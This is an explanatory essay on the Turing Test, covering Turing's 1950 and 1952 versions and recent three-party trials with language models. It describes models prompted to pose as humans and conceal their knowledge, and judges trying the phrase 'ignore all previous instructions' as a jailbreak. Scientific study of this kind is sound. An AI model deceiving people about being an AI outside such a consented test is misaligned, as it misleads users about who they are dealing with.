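# The Turing Test as a criterion of machine intelligence, and what it can show about understanding rules

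## What Turing proposed

The Turing Test is a proposed criterion of machine intelligence. A judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden contestants, one human and one machine, and then has to say which is which. If judges mistake the machine for the human often enough, the machine passes, and supporters of the test hold that we then have good reason to call it intelligent. Alan Turing (1912–1954), the English mathematician who laid the theoretical groundwork for the modern computer in 1936, published the idea in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1950 and called it the "imitation game". Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued over it ever since. Some have also adapted it to test for other things, and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in *The Turing Test* (2024), mentions versions for creativity, empathy, consciousness and moral agency.

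### Why a game

Turing (1950) opens *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those definitions were to follow ordinary usage, they would have to come from a survey of how people use the words, such as a Gallup poll, which Turing calls absurd. He does not say why, but a poll would measure how people in 1950 talked about machines, when most had never seen a computer, rather than what machines could do. Within the first paragraph, he therefore replaces the question with a closely related one about how a machine would do in a game. Later in the paper he calls the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

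He did not hold strictly to that position. On the radio two years later, he conceded that the new question was not the same as the old one but said it came "near enough for our present purpose". Robin Gandy, a logician and friend of Turing's, remembered the paper as propaganda, meant to persuade philosophers and scientists to take computers seriously as more than calculating engines. Gandy also recalled, in remarks the philosopher Jack Copeland quotes in his introduction to the paper, that Turing wrote it quickly and read passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle.

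Turing does not seem to have defined thinking as success in the game, although writers on the subject often report that he did. Copeland finds no support for that reading in the text. Turing himself raises the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine could lose the game, just as a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Turing calls the objection a strong one and replies only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play well. Success is therefore supposed to be sufficient for thinking but not necessary. Copeland compares it to breathing unaided, which shows that a person is alive, although a person can be alive without doing so.

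### The game of 1950

The first version of Turing's test involves three people and no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and a judge (C), whom Turing calls the interrogator, sits in another. The judge knows the two only as X and Y and has to work out which is the man. The man tries to make the judge get it wrong. For example, if the judge asks how long his hair is, he may claim to have a shingled cut with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the judge, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the real woman and that the judge should ignore the other player, but this doesn't help because the man can write the same thing.

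Turing wanted the answers typed, ideally over a teleprinter link between the rooms, so that tone of voice would not help the judge. When a machine plays, typing also separates physical from intellectual capacities, so that only the intellectual ones count. Turing saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh. He did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, any more than a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Contestants may boast about their strength or charm as much as they like, but the judge cannot demand a demonstration.

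The machine now takes the man's part and tries to make the judge pick the wrong contestant, while the human contestant still helps the judge. Turing assumes that the machine's best strategy is to answer as a person naturally would. In his sample questions, the imagined contestant is asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge and declines, saying it never could write poetry. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, it waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but it looks deliberate, since he later explains that a machine built for the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

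It remains unclear whom the machine is supposed to imitate. Taken literally, Turing's description has the machine play the man's part and so pretend to be a woman, and some commentators have read him that way. Later in the same paper, though, he gives the other part to a man, and *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) identifies four different pairings of contestants in all. The philosopher James Moor defends the standard interpretation, which almost everyone now uses, in which a machine competes against a human and gender plays no role. Copeland agrees, citing Turing's other statements. In 1952 Turing has the machine pretend to be "a man", and in a 1951 talk he speaks of imitating a brain.

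### The comparison and the forecast

Turing asks whether the judge will go wrong as often when a machine plays as when the game is between a man and a woman. On this reading, the man-woman game sets the pass mark as well as introducing the idea. Suppose, with invented figures, that men fool the judge in 40 games out of 100. A machine then does well if it fools the judge in about 40 out of 100, even though the judge is still doing better than guessing. If men manage only 15, the pass mark drops to 15.

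Scholars disagree about the role of the man-woman game. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, thought it a red herring, whereas Copeland treats it as part of the scoring, and *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) adopts his protocol. Turing's wording favours Copeland, because the comparison with that game is in one of the questions he expressly offers as replacements for "Can machines think?". But Turing does not return to the comparison, and when he restates his question later in the paper, he asks only whether a computer could play its part "satisfactorily".

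Turing does give a number later, but only as a forecast. He believed that in about fifty years programmers would have computers playing so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the contestants correctly after five minutes of questioning. The judge would therefore be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time, compared with half the time if he tossed a coin. A machine that fulfilled the forecast could still lose more than twice as often as it won. Some authors have reversed the figure, writing that Turing predicted computers would deceive the judge 70 per cent of the time. In *The Essential Turing* (2004), Copeland traces this error to several publications.

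Turing's forecast is separate from his test. He was guessing how far engineers would have got by about the year 2000, and he could be wrong about that even if the test is a good one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Turing Test*, the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges are fixed only in the prediction and can be adjusted in the test. Turing never set a duration for the game or a number of rounds. Proudfoot finds three rival ways of scoring in the literature: some authors take the forecast's figures as the pass mark, some require the machine to do better than chance at passing for the human, and some use the comparison with the man-woman game. A machine could pass by one of these methods and fail by another, so whether a program has passed the Turing Test depends on the scoring method.

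Turing also predicted that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and instead gave nearly half of the paper to nine objections: the theological objection, the "heads in the sand" objection (the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful), the mathematical objection, the arguments from consciousness and from various disabilities, Lady Lovelace's objection (a computer originates nothing), and the arguments from continuity in the nervous system, informality of behaviour and extrasensory perception.

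### Chess in 1948, a jury in 1952

Turing had tried out this form of test earlier. His 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory in London, "Intelligent Machinery", closes with what he calls a little experiment. It uses a "paper machine", a set of written instructions for playing chess that a human operator works through by hand. A rather poor player sits in one room, and a second rather poor player and the operator sit in another. The first player plays a game against either the second player or the paper machine, with only the moves passing between the rooms, and may find it quite hard to tell which opponent he has. Turing says he had carried out a less idealised version of this experiment. The report was not published until 1968.

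In *Turing's First Imitation Game*, Temtsin and Bartneck (2026) offer an unusual explanation for Turing's choice of poor chess players. Studies of chess suggest that strong players rely largely on recognising familiar positions, while weaker ones depend more on searching through possible moves, as the paper machine does. A weak player concentrating on the board is therefore closer to the machine, and Temtsin and Bartneck read the 1948 game as a test of how machine-like people can become under strict rules. Their reading fits a remark elsewhere in Turing's 1948 report that a man approximates a machine when he concentrates so as to shut out distractions. A plainer explanation is that a strong player would have easily beaten the chess instructions of 1948 and realised at once that the opponent was not a person.

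That explanation also fits Turing's view in the report that whether we see intelligence in a thing depends partly on us. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, he held, we feel little temptation to call it intelligent. An expert judge can do this more easily and so is harder to impress, and in 1952 Turing stipulated that the judges should not be experts on machines. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) instead explains the non-expert judge as a light-hearted challenge to critics who were sure that human beings could never be equalled.

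Turing presented the 1952 version in a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. It was recorded on 10 January and broadcast twice that month. The BBC estimated the audience at about 100,000, according to Proudfoot's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* in IEEE Spectrum. In this version, a jury replaces the single judge and questions one contestant at a time. The contestant is sometimes a machine and sometimes a man, since otherwise jurors could answer "machine" every time without thinking. The machine must fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury, and again Turing gives no figure. Jurors may ask or assert anything, including that the contestant is only pretending to be a man. The machine may pause before answering or make spelling mistakes. Turing suggests calling machines that pass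 "Grade A" machines, to avoid prejudging whether they think.

Copeland considers this design worse than the 1950 one. A juror who faces a single contestant and is determined not to be fooled tends to suspect that every contestant is a machine. At a competition of this form at Dartmouth College in January 2000, judges mistook humans for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human. A judge who compares two contestants, one of whom must be human, cannot call both machines.

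In the broadcast Newman supposed that a machine would not stand any chance for a long time with "no questions barred", and Turing agreed: "at least 100 years, I should say." That puts success no earlier than 2052, half a century after the date in his earlier forecast. Copeland reconciles the two forecasts by taking them to concern different achievements, a 30 per cent error rate after five minutes in the 1950 forecast and something more substantial in the 1952 one. This is plausible, though it does not fully explain the difference, because the judge of 1950 could already ask about almost anything. Turing may also have become more careful. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that a poor reception of the *Mind* paper had made him excessively cautious.

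### Computers, programs and language models

Turing admits only digital computers to his game, and he explains them by comparing them to a human computer. In 1950 a "computer" could still be a person employed to do calculations. Turing describes such a person as working with paper and a book of fixed rules, with no authority to deviate from them in any detail. A digital computer has three parts that do the same work. The store holds information, as the person's paper does. The executive unit carries out single operations, such as adding two numbers. The control ensures that the machine carries out its instructions correctly and in the right order. The book of rules goes into the store as a table of instructions, and programming a machine means putting the appropriate table into it.

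A typical instruction is to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in position 4302. Other instructions are conditional, such as going next to the instruction in position 6707 if position 4505 contains 0, and otherwise carrying on in order. Conditional instructions let a short program do a long job, because the machine can repeat the same steps until a condition changes. Turing compares this to a mother who wants Tommy to call at the cobbler's every morning to see whether her shoes are ready. She can ask him afresh each day, or she can pin up one notice in the hall with instructions to call each morning and to destroy the notice once he comes home with the shoes.

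Given enough storage and speed, a digital computer can imitate any other machine that moves in steps between a finite number of distinct states, including any other digital computer. Turing called this property universality. It reduces his question to whether some program would make a suitably large and fast computer play the game well. He estimated that about a billion binary digits of storage would be enough. Sixty programmers working at his own pace of roughly a thousand digits a day would need fifty years to write that much, provided they discarded nothing. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a simple program resembling a child's mind and then teaching it, partly through signals of reward and punishment. A reward would make the events that led to it more likely to happen again. He had tried this on one such machine, with what he considered little success.

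Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots and the usual contestants in recent Turing Tests, also get their abilities from training, though not quite the kind Turing had in mind. A language model consists of a very large collection of adjustable numbers and fixed arithmetic that uses them to turn any stretch of text into a probability for each possible next piece (a word or part of a word). The numbers start out random. During training, a program takes passages from an enormous body of text, uses the model to calculate these probabilities, and looks up the piece that actually comes next. If the model gave that piece the probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The program then shifts every number slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this many times. To write, the model picks a next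 piece according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

At that stage it can continue a document, but its replies in conversation are erratic. Developers usually train it further on examples of good replies, and then with a reward signal based on how people, other models or automatic checks rate its replies. This last stage is close to Turing's rewards and punishments. It also has a side effect he expected, which is that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. The computer still follows a book of rules in his sense, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers. The model can produce sentences about being polite or keeping promises without a programmer having written any instruction about either.

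### Two senses of following a rule

A computer running a language model follows rules at every step in the sense that it executes a program. This does not show that it follows rules as people do, or that it never could, because "following a rule" has two senses. The controller at a pedestrian crossing executes a program rule that turns the cars' light red if someone has pressed the button and forty seconds have passed. The driver who brakes follows a rule of conduct, Turing's term for a precept that one can be conscious of and act on, and stopping at red lights is his own example. She knows what the rule is for. She would probably edge over the line to let an ambulance through, and might be tempted to ignore the light if she were late for work. The controller executes its instruction without knowing that there are cars, and cannot do otherwise unless it malfunctions. Whether a machine that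 executes program rules might also understand a rule of conduct is a separate question, and behaviour alone may not answer it, since a creature can act as a rule requires without understanding its purpose. In the 1952 broadcast, Jefferson gave the example of a dog that learns to keep its muddy paws off the cushions because getting on them is "a venture that doesn't pay", but has no idea that mud damages the fabric.

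## Turing Tests run on language models

Experiments can show how often a language model fools a judge, regardless of what that implies about its understanding. Three research teams have recently run Turing's three-party game with language models as contestants, and their results differ widely. At the University of California San Diego, judges mistook the best machine for the human in almost three quarters of its games. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, judges mistook a machine for the human in one game out of 37. In a Finnish trial, judges identified the human correctly about half the time.

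### Earlier contests

For decades, programs did poorly at the game. According to *A Rigorous Turing Test*, no entrant in the Loebner Prize, an annual competition held from 1991 to 2019, ever won the silver medal for fooling half the judges in the three-party version. In 2014, the organisers of an event marking sixty years since Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. They used Turing's forecast as the pass mark. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges may have attributed its clumsy conversation to the character's age and nationality.

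Language models did better almost at once, though in easier games. About 1.5 million people played "Human or Not?", an online game in which they chatted with a partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a program. When the partner was a program, they guessed correctly 60 per cent of the time. In a later trial with five-minute conversations, judges called OpenAI's GPT-4 human in 54 per cent of games and its successor, GPT-4o, human in 77 per cent.

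Each judge in those games faced a single contestant. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) give two reasons to think this helps the machine. The judge can compare the contestant only with a general idea of how people write, and a trusting judge can call every contestant human.

### Five minutes in San Diego

Jones and Bergen released their first results in 2025 and the full paper, which added a longer version of the game, in May 2026. For the five-minute games they recruited 126 psychology students at their university and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human contestant. The judge saw two chat windows side by side and could write up to 300 characters at a time. The software delayed the machine's messages according to their length,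 so that judges could not identify it by its speed. When time ran out, or earlier if they wished, the judges picked the contestant they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The 1,023 games had a median length of 4.2 minutes and eight messages, or roughly four questions to each contestant.

The programs tested were three language models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and Llama 3.1 from Meta, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitates a psychotherapist by looking for key words in a message and fitting them into stored replies. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 each played under two sets of instructions. The shorter set told the model that it was in a Turing Test and should convince the judge that it was human. It also supplied background the human contestants would have, such as recent news, the rules of the game and, for the student games, the current psychology courses. The longer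 set added a persona prompt, which told the model to play a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang.

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games and Llama 3.1 won 56 per cent. Without it, they won 36 and 38 per cent. ELIZA, a very simple program from the 1960s, won 23 per cent, and GPT-4o, which played only without the persona, did no better, at 21 per cent. GPT-4.5 without the persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA with either group of judges.

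Every program in the trial fooled students less often than Prolific workers. Llama 3.1 with the persona won 65 per cent of its games against Prolific workers but 45 per cent against students. GPT-4.5 with the persona won a majority against both groups, with 76 per cent against Prolific workers and 69 per cent against students. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on what they shared with the human contestant, such as the latest slang or the places to have lunch on campus. If so, the test is stricter when the judge and the human contestant have such knowledge in common.

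### What the persona prompt does

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, which raises the question of whether the model or the people who wrote the prompt deserve the credit. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt because it worked best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. They argue that the choice does not undermine the result, because every program needs instructions of some kind, and a language model with none would lose at once by identifying itself as an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model, which would make the prompt unnecessary.

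This is a reasonable defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can imitate a person, but a weaker defence of the claim that it knows how to. The prompt without the persona stated that the model was in a Turing Test and what its goal was, but the model evidently did not work out what would make it seem human. A person in the same position would not usually need to be told to write casually, whereas Jones and Bergen concede that even capable models cannot yet easily infer this for themselves.

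A persona can also lower the judge's expectations. In the earlier trial with one contestant per game, the prompt described the model as not very knowledgeable and bad at maths, and *A Rigorous Turing Test* compares this to Eugene Goostman's boyish character. Such excuses should help less when the judge is also talking to a real person. A judge who finds both contestants unhelpful must still choose one as the human, and Jones and Bergen point out that a winning machine must seem more human than at least half of the real people it meets. But those people had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether they would have done as well as the model if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Part of GPT-4.5's lead may therefore come from a good strategy that the human contestants were not given.

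### Why a tie needs a control

A machine can win 50 per cent of its games either because judges cannot tell it from a person or because they are not trying to. A student who clicks through the rounds for course credit and chooses at random gives every machine that same win rate, however bad it is. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule this out. If all the judges had been guessing, ELIZA would also have won about half of its games, but it won significantly fewer in both groups.

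ELIZA's win rate of 23 per cent also limits the share of verdicts that could have been guesses. If a share *g* of the verdicts were coin tosses and the remaining judges always recognised ELIZA, it would win *g*/2 of its games, so *g* would be 46 per cent. The true share was probably lower, because some judges had a reason for judging ELIZA human. One wrote that it was sarcastic, and another doubted that an AI would be so rude.

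Random guessing would not explain GPT-4.5's 73 per cent win rate, even if 46 per cent of verdicts were guesses. Those guesses would contribute only 23 percentage points. The other 50 would have to come from the remaining 54 per cent of verdicts, which means that judges who were not guessing would have picked GPT-4.5 about 93 per cent of the time. Guessing moves every win rate towards 50 per cent, so it lowers a strong machine's rate and cannot raise a weak machine's rate above half.

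The chance mark has a further problem, which ELIZA does not solve. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent, and a small trial makes that easier. The usual test statistic is

*z* = (*w* − 0.5) / √(0.25/*n*),

where *w* is the win rate and *n* the number of games. A value below about −1.64 counts as significantly below chance. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of its 76 games against Prolific workers, which is 42 per cent and gives a *z* of about −1.4, so it passed with that group. If it had won at the same rate over 304 games, *z* would have been about −2.8 and it would have failed. The model would have been no worse, but the experimenters would have had more evidence. For this reason a win rate significantly above 50 per cent, such as GPT-4.5 achieved with the persona, is much better evidence than a tie.

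### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Critics of the early results suspected that five minutes was too short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with games fixed at fifteen minutes. The 205 participants, recruited through Prolific, played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per game. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the same persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and Llama 3.1 won 56 per cent, while ELIZA fell to 17 per cent. GPT-5's lead over the human contestants was only just significant, and Llama's was not significant.

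The length of the game may still matter. Among Prolific workers, Llama's win rate had been 65 per cent in the shorter game and ELIZA's 27 per cent, so both did about ten points worse when judges had longer. With samples of this size, Llama's drop could be due to chance, but a drop is what one would expect, and *A Rigorous Turing Test* asks whether a still longer game would reduce the machines' success further. A similar comparison isn't possible for the best contestant, because the model changed from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 at the same time as the length of the game.

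### A game without a time limit

The Canterbury team tried to follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible, including his comparison of the machine game with the man-woman game. They recruited 210 people for 84 games, half of each kind, and kept 37 of each after excluding those in which the server failed or a player misunderstood their role. Nobody played more than once. Because Turing wanted judges who were not experts on machines, the team excluded computer scientists and philosophers from the machine game. Judges sat in a room with two laptops, one for each contestant, after practising with a dummy chatbot. They could ask questions for as long as they liked, and gave their verdict by sticking notes marked "COMPUTER" and "HUMAN" on the laptops.

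GPT-4-Turbo, the only language model in the trial, fooled one of 37 judges. In the man-woman game, the men fooled the judges in 21 of 37 games, or 57 per cent. The machine clearly failed by Turing's own standard, which compares how often judges are wrong in the two games.

The team suggests that shorter time limits may explain why other researchers found that machines pass, but its own figures give this little support. Judges took about 14 minutes on average to identify the machine and 24 to decide between the man and the woman, and only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes. However, the length of a game did not significantly predict whether the verdict was right. This is weak evidence either way, because only one verdict in the machine games was wrong. A better comparison is with San Diego, where judges had 15 minutes, slightly more than the Canterbury average for the machine games,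 and still did no better than chance against GPT-5.

The model and the prompt are more obvious differences. The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo, which they chose over GPT-4 because it cost less. It dates from 2023 and was several generations old when they published this version of their paper in August 2026. Their very different prompt told the model to be a student at Canterbury who made frequent grammatical mistakes but answered in formal language, in no more than two sentences, and seldom asked a question back. Formal language with frequent mistakes is an odd combination for a student in a chat. The prompt also told the model to wait before answering, as a person would. A language model cannot do this by itself, because it only produces text and other software controls when the text appears. Unless the chat program added a delay, the speed of the replies could have revealed that they came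 from a machine.

The size of the defeat is a reason to suspect something of this kind. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate was 3 per cent, far below ELIZA's 23 per cent in San Diego. GPT-4-Turbo probably isn't a worse conversationalist than ELIZA, so either the Canterbury judges were much better or something about the model's messages made it easy to spot. However, a smaller trial that the Canterbury team reviews had a similar result, with judges identifying ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games.

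### The game in Finnish

The successes in San Diego were in one language and one country, for which the models had plenty of training text. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because there is less Finnish text to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. In earlier experiments with human imitators, even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in the country, found it difficult to pass as members of the Finnish majority.

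Their trial took place online in May 2026 with GPT-5.2. Each of the 36 participants judged one game while playing as the human contestant in another. In each round, the judge wrote a question, saw both answers together, chose which contestant they thought was human and gave a reason. Judges had to complete at least three rounds before giving a final verdict. There was no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were too uncertain to count either way. The judges did not beat chance, although the researchers had predicted that they would.

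Segersven and Henttonen also tried to reduce the experimenter's part in the machine's performance. They described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. The suggested prompt, much like the persona prompt used in San Diego, instructed the model to seem ordinary rather than intelligent or helpful, to pose as someone aged 18 to 35, to write quickly and casually, to forget details sometimes and to avoid lists and balanced arguments. Having the model write the prompt weakens the objection that models pass only because researchers tell them how, though the researchers still had to ask for it. They also added one instruction of their own, to make each answer about as long as the human's. They admit that this may have helped the machine, because judges could not use length as a clue.

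We can't conclude much from a tie in only 36 games. If an uncertain verdict counts as half right, judges' true accuracy could have been anywhere from about 35 to 68 per cent. There was also no weak machine like ELIZA to show that judges could detect one. Their mistakes are some evidence that they were trying. Sixteen judges said in at least one round that they had recognised the human by colloquial Finnish, in 23 rounds altogether. They were right in two of those rounds, wrong in 15 and uncertain in six. People who guess are not wrong that consistently, so these judges were following a rule of thumb, which misled them because the model wrote casually.

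### Three pass marks

The three ways of scoring a Turing Test can be applied to the same results. The benchmarks for chance and for Turing's forecast are fixed, but the benchmark from the man-woman game has to be measured, and the only one from these trials is Canterbury's 57 per cent. Jones and Bergen did not run the man-woman game, so applying that benchmark to their results means using a figure from different judges in another country. For the five-minute games, the table combines results from students and Prolific workers.

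| Contestant in the San Diego games | Win rate | Chance (50%) | Turing's forecast (30%) | Man-woman game (57%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | Pass | Pass | Misses by half a point |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| ELIZA | 23% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
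| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| GPT-5 with persona, 15 minutes | 59% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Llama 3.1 with persona, 15 minutes | 56% | Pass | Pass | Misses by one point |
| ELIZA, 15 minutes | 17% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 pass by every method when they have a persona. Without one, whether they pass depends on the method and on who the judges are. Both models meet the chance mark with Prolific workers but fall below even 30 per cent with students.

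Turing's forecast sets a very low pass mark for a test of intelligence, because a keyword program from the 1960s can almost reach it by luck. That program, ELIZA, won 20 of its 73 five-minute games against Prolific workers, and two more wins would have put it over 30 per cent.

The man-woman mark is stricter than chance here, which is surprising because one would expect women to be taken for women more often than men are. But 37 games give only a rough estimate. The men's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41 to 72 per cent, so we can't conclude anything from Llama's narrow misses or tell whether the mark is really above chance. *A Rigorous Turing Test* does not claim that its data favour one mark over another, and recommends the man-woman game because it is closer to what Turing wrote. A reliable man-woman mark would need many more games, played by the same kind of people who judge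 the machine.

The choice of method does not explain the conflict between the San Diego and Canterbury results, because GPT-4-Turbo's 3 per cent fails and GPT-4.5's 73 per cent passes by every method. The conflict comes from what happened during the games.

### What judges asked and what misled them

Turing imagined a judge who asked for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, but few judges now set such tasks. In San Diego, judges made small talk about the contestant's day or job in 61 per cent of the five-minute games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. They asked directly whether the contestant was human in 19 per cent. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, presumably because they knew that computers are good at both.

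Questions about the weather and human experiences were popular, but judges did worst when they asked them, perhaps because people have written so much about these subjects that a language model has plenty to imitate. Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a language model abandon its instructions ("ignore all previous instructions"). These tactics were rare, and the judges who thought of them may have been better judges to begin with.

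When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style (27 per cent of reasons) or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent), and some could only say that it felt right. Judges were more accurate when they gave either of two less common reasons: how a contestant dealt with questions, for instance by always asking one in return, or a contestant's lack of knowledge. A contestant who did not know something that any AI should know was likely to be the human. To pass as human, a machine now has to hide some of its knowledge, just as Turing's machine had to slow down its arithmetic.

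The Finnish judges made a similar mistake with style. One judge asked the contestants what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer, in slangy Finnish with a comma missing, was not to worry so much about what others think. The other was to take up exercise earlier and buy Bitcoin at 18. The judge ignored the content and wrongly chose the slangy answer as the human's, which Segersven and Henttonen present as a representative example of judging by language. Judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right, while those who relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, or on the known habits of language models were right more often than wrong. The two researchers sorted the judges' reasons into these categories themselves and at first disagreed on 39 per cent of them, so the comparison between strategies is approximate.

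According to Segersven and Henttonen, when the same kind of game was played only between people, language was consistently the best clue, because outsiders got the local idiom wrong. Language models get the idiom right, so language is now a bad clue. They also mention an earlier trial with rock climbers in which the model used the right slang and got the facts right, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were unconvincing. This seems to conflict with the San Diego finding that questions about human experiences were of little use, but the climbers were asking about an experience they all knew well and could compare the answers with their own.

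The evidence is mixed on whether knowing more about AI helps judges recognise machines. In San Diego, judges who said they knew a lot about language models or used them often were no more accurate. The clearest evidence that knowledge helps comes from a much larger project. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a preprint by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (current version September 2025), reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, and 33 AI experts recognised machine answers more accurately. Self-reported knowledge may be quite different from expertise.

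Judges in those tests saw finished answers, one at a time, and said whether a person or a machine had produced them. Unlike the judge in the imitation game, they could not ask questions. Conversation was one of six tasks; the others were captioning images, associating words, estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting where people look. In the conversation task, judges recognised human contributions as human 66 per cent of the time and machine contributions as machine-made 47 per cent of the time. The average, about 57 per cent, is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The judges were also given some easy "catch" questions, which serve the same purpose as ELIZA, and identified the machine in more than three quarters of them.

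In the same project, judges called conversations between two people human only 64 per cent of the time, so real people often failed to convince them. Simple computer programs that Zhang and colleagues trained to tell human answers from machine answers did much better than the human judges. The answers therefore differed in ways that people mostly missed. A machine that passes a Turing Test is indistinguishable from a human to a particular group of judges, but other judges, human or machine, might still tell the two apart.

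### Why the results differ

The Canterbury team favours time as the explanation, but it is probably the least promising one. Models did well in fifteen-minute games in San Diego and in Finnish games of half an hour or more, and Zhang and colleagues found that longer conversations made judges only slightly better. The Canterbury team recommends allowing about 44 minutes for each game, enough for nearly all of its own man-woman games to finish. That is a sensible way to remove the doubt, but the extra time would need to have a very large effect to reduce 59 per cent to 3.

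Differences between the judges are a more plausible explanation for the gap. The Canterbury judges had practised and played one game each in a quiet room, while the San Diego judges played several games online with nobody watching and may have been less careful. Still, ELIZA's poor score shows that the San Diego judges could detect a bad imitation. When Zhang and colleagues compared judges in a laboratory with judges online, the laboratory group was only slightly more accurate at recognising conversations. Attentiveness could explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it.

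That leaves the model and the prompt, and these trials do not separate their effects. GPT-4-Turbo was older than the models that passed, but age cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 with a persona prompt persuaded about half of its judges in the easier game with one contestant. The prompt clearly matters a great deal, because the San Diego team doubled GPT-4.5's win rate by changing only the prompt. I think the Canterbury result was due mostly to a prompt that asked for formal answers and partly to an older model. Unnatural timing may have made the prompt's effect worse. Repeating the Canterbury game with GPT-4-Turbo and the San Diego persona prompt, and then with a newer model and the original Canterbury prompt, would test this directly.

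## Whether the test measures intelligence or likeness to a person

The experiments measure how often judges mistake a machine for a person, which may be weak evidence of intelligence. Some critics think the test is too easy, because people readily see a mind where there is none. Others think it is too hard, because an intelligent machine need not resemble a person. Both groups can be right, since how hard the test is depends largely on who the judge is and what the judge asks.

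### Simple programs and willing judges

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the program ELIZA, experimented with it between 1964 and 1967. Some users believed it was psychoanalysing them intelligently and asked for time alone with it. In *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* (2025), a report in the magazine Communications of the ACM on a meeting at the Royal Society in London, the computer scientist Alan Kay recalls that this shocked Weizenbaum, who had not realised that a few minutes with a simple program could delude quite normal people. The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because it can converse. Peter Millican, an Oxford philosopher, told the meeting that the effect somewhat undermines the Turing Test, because deceiving people turned out to be much easier than anyone had expected.

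Weizenbaum's users knew that they were typing to a computer but wrongly thought that it understood them. The Turing Test counts a different mistake, which is identifying the machine as the human. The judge has to decide only which contestant is human, not whether the machine understands anything. Even a judge who believes that both contestants have rich inner lives must choose between them, and has a real person for comparison. This is probably why ELIZA did so badly in San Diego despite the impression it made in the 1960s. The ELIZA effect is a greater danger in games with a single contestant, and greater still outside any test.

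Eugene Goostman is the usual example of a program that passed without deserving to. Three programmers began developing it in St Petersburg in 2001, giving it the character of a 13-year-old boy with a pet guinea pig and a gynaecologist father. One of them, Vladimir Veselov, explained that a boy of that age is "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing". At the 2014 event, the program convinced ten of 30 judges (33 per cent) that it was human in five-minute conversations, and the organiser, Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading, declared that it had passed. Two fewer judges would have left it short of the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast. It had convinced 29 per cent at a similar contest two years earlier. It was not the first program to pass by Warwick's standard, because PC Therapist had fooled five of ten judges in 1991.

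The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a conversation with Goostman soon after the announcement. The program did not answer when asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. It said a camel had "something between 2 and 4" legs, perhaps three, and later gave the same answer for an ant. It also kept changing the subject, for instance by asking where Aaronson was from. A judge who asks a few easy factual questions and notices evasive answers can therefore expose it quickly.

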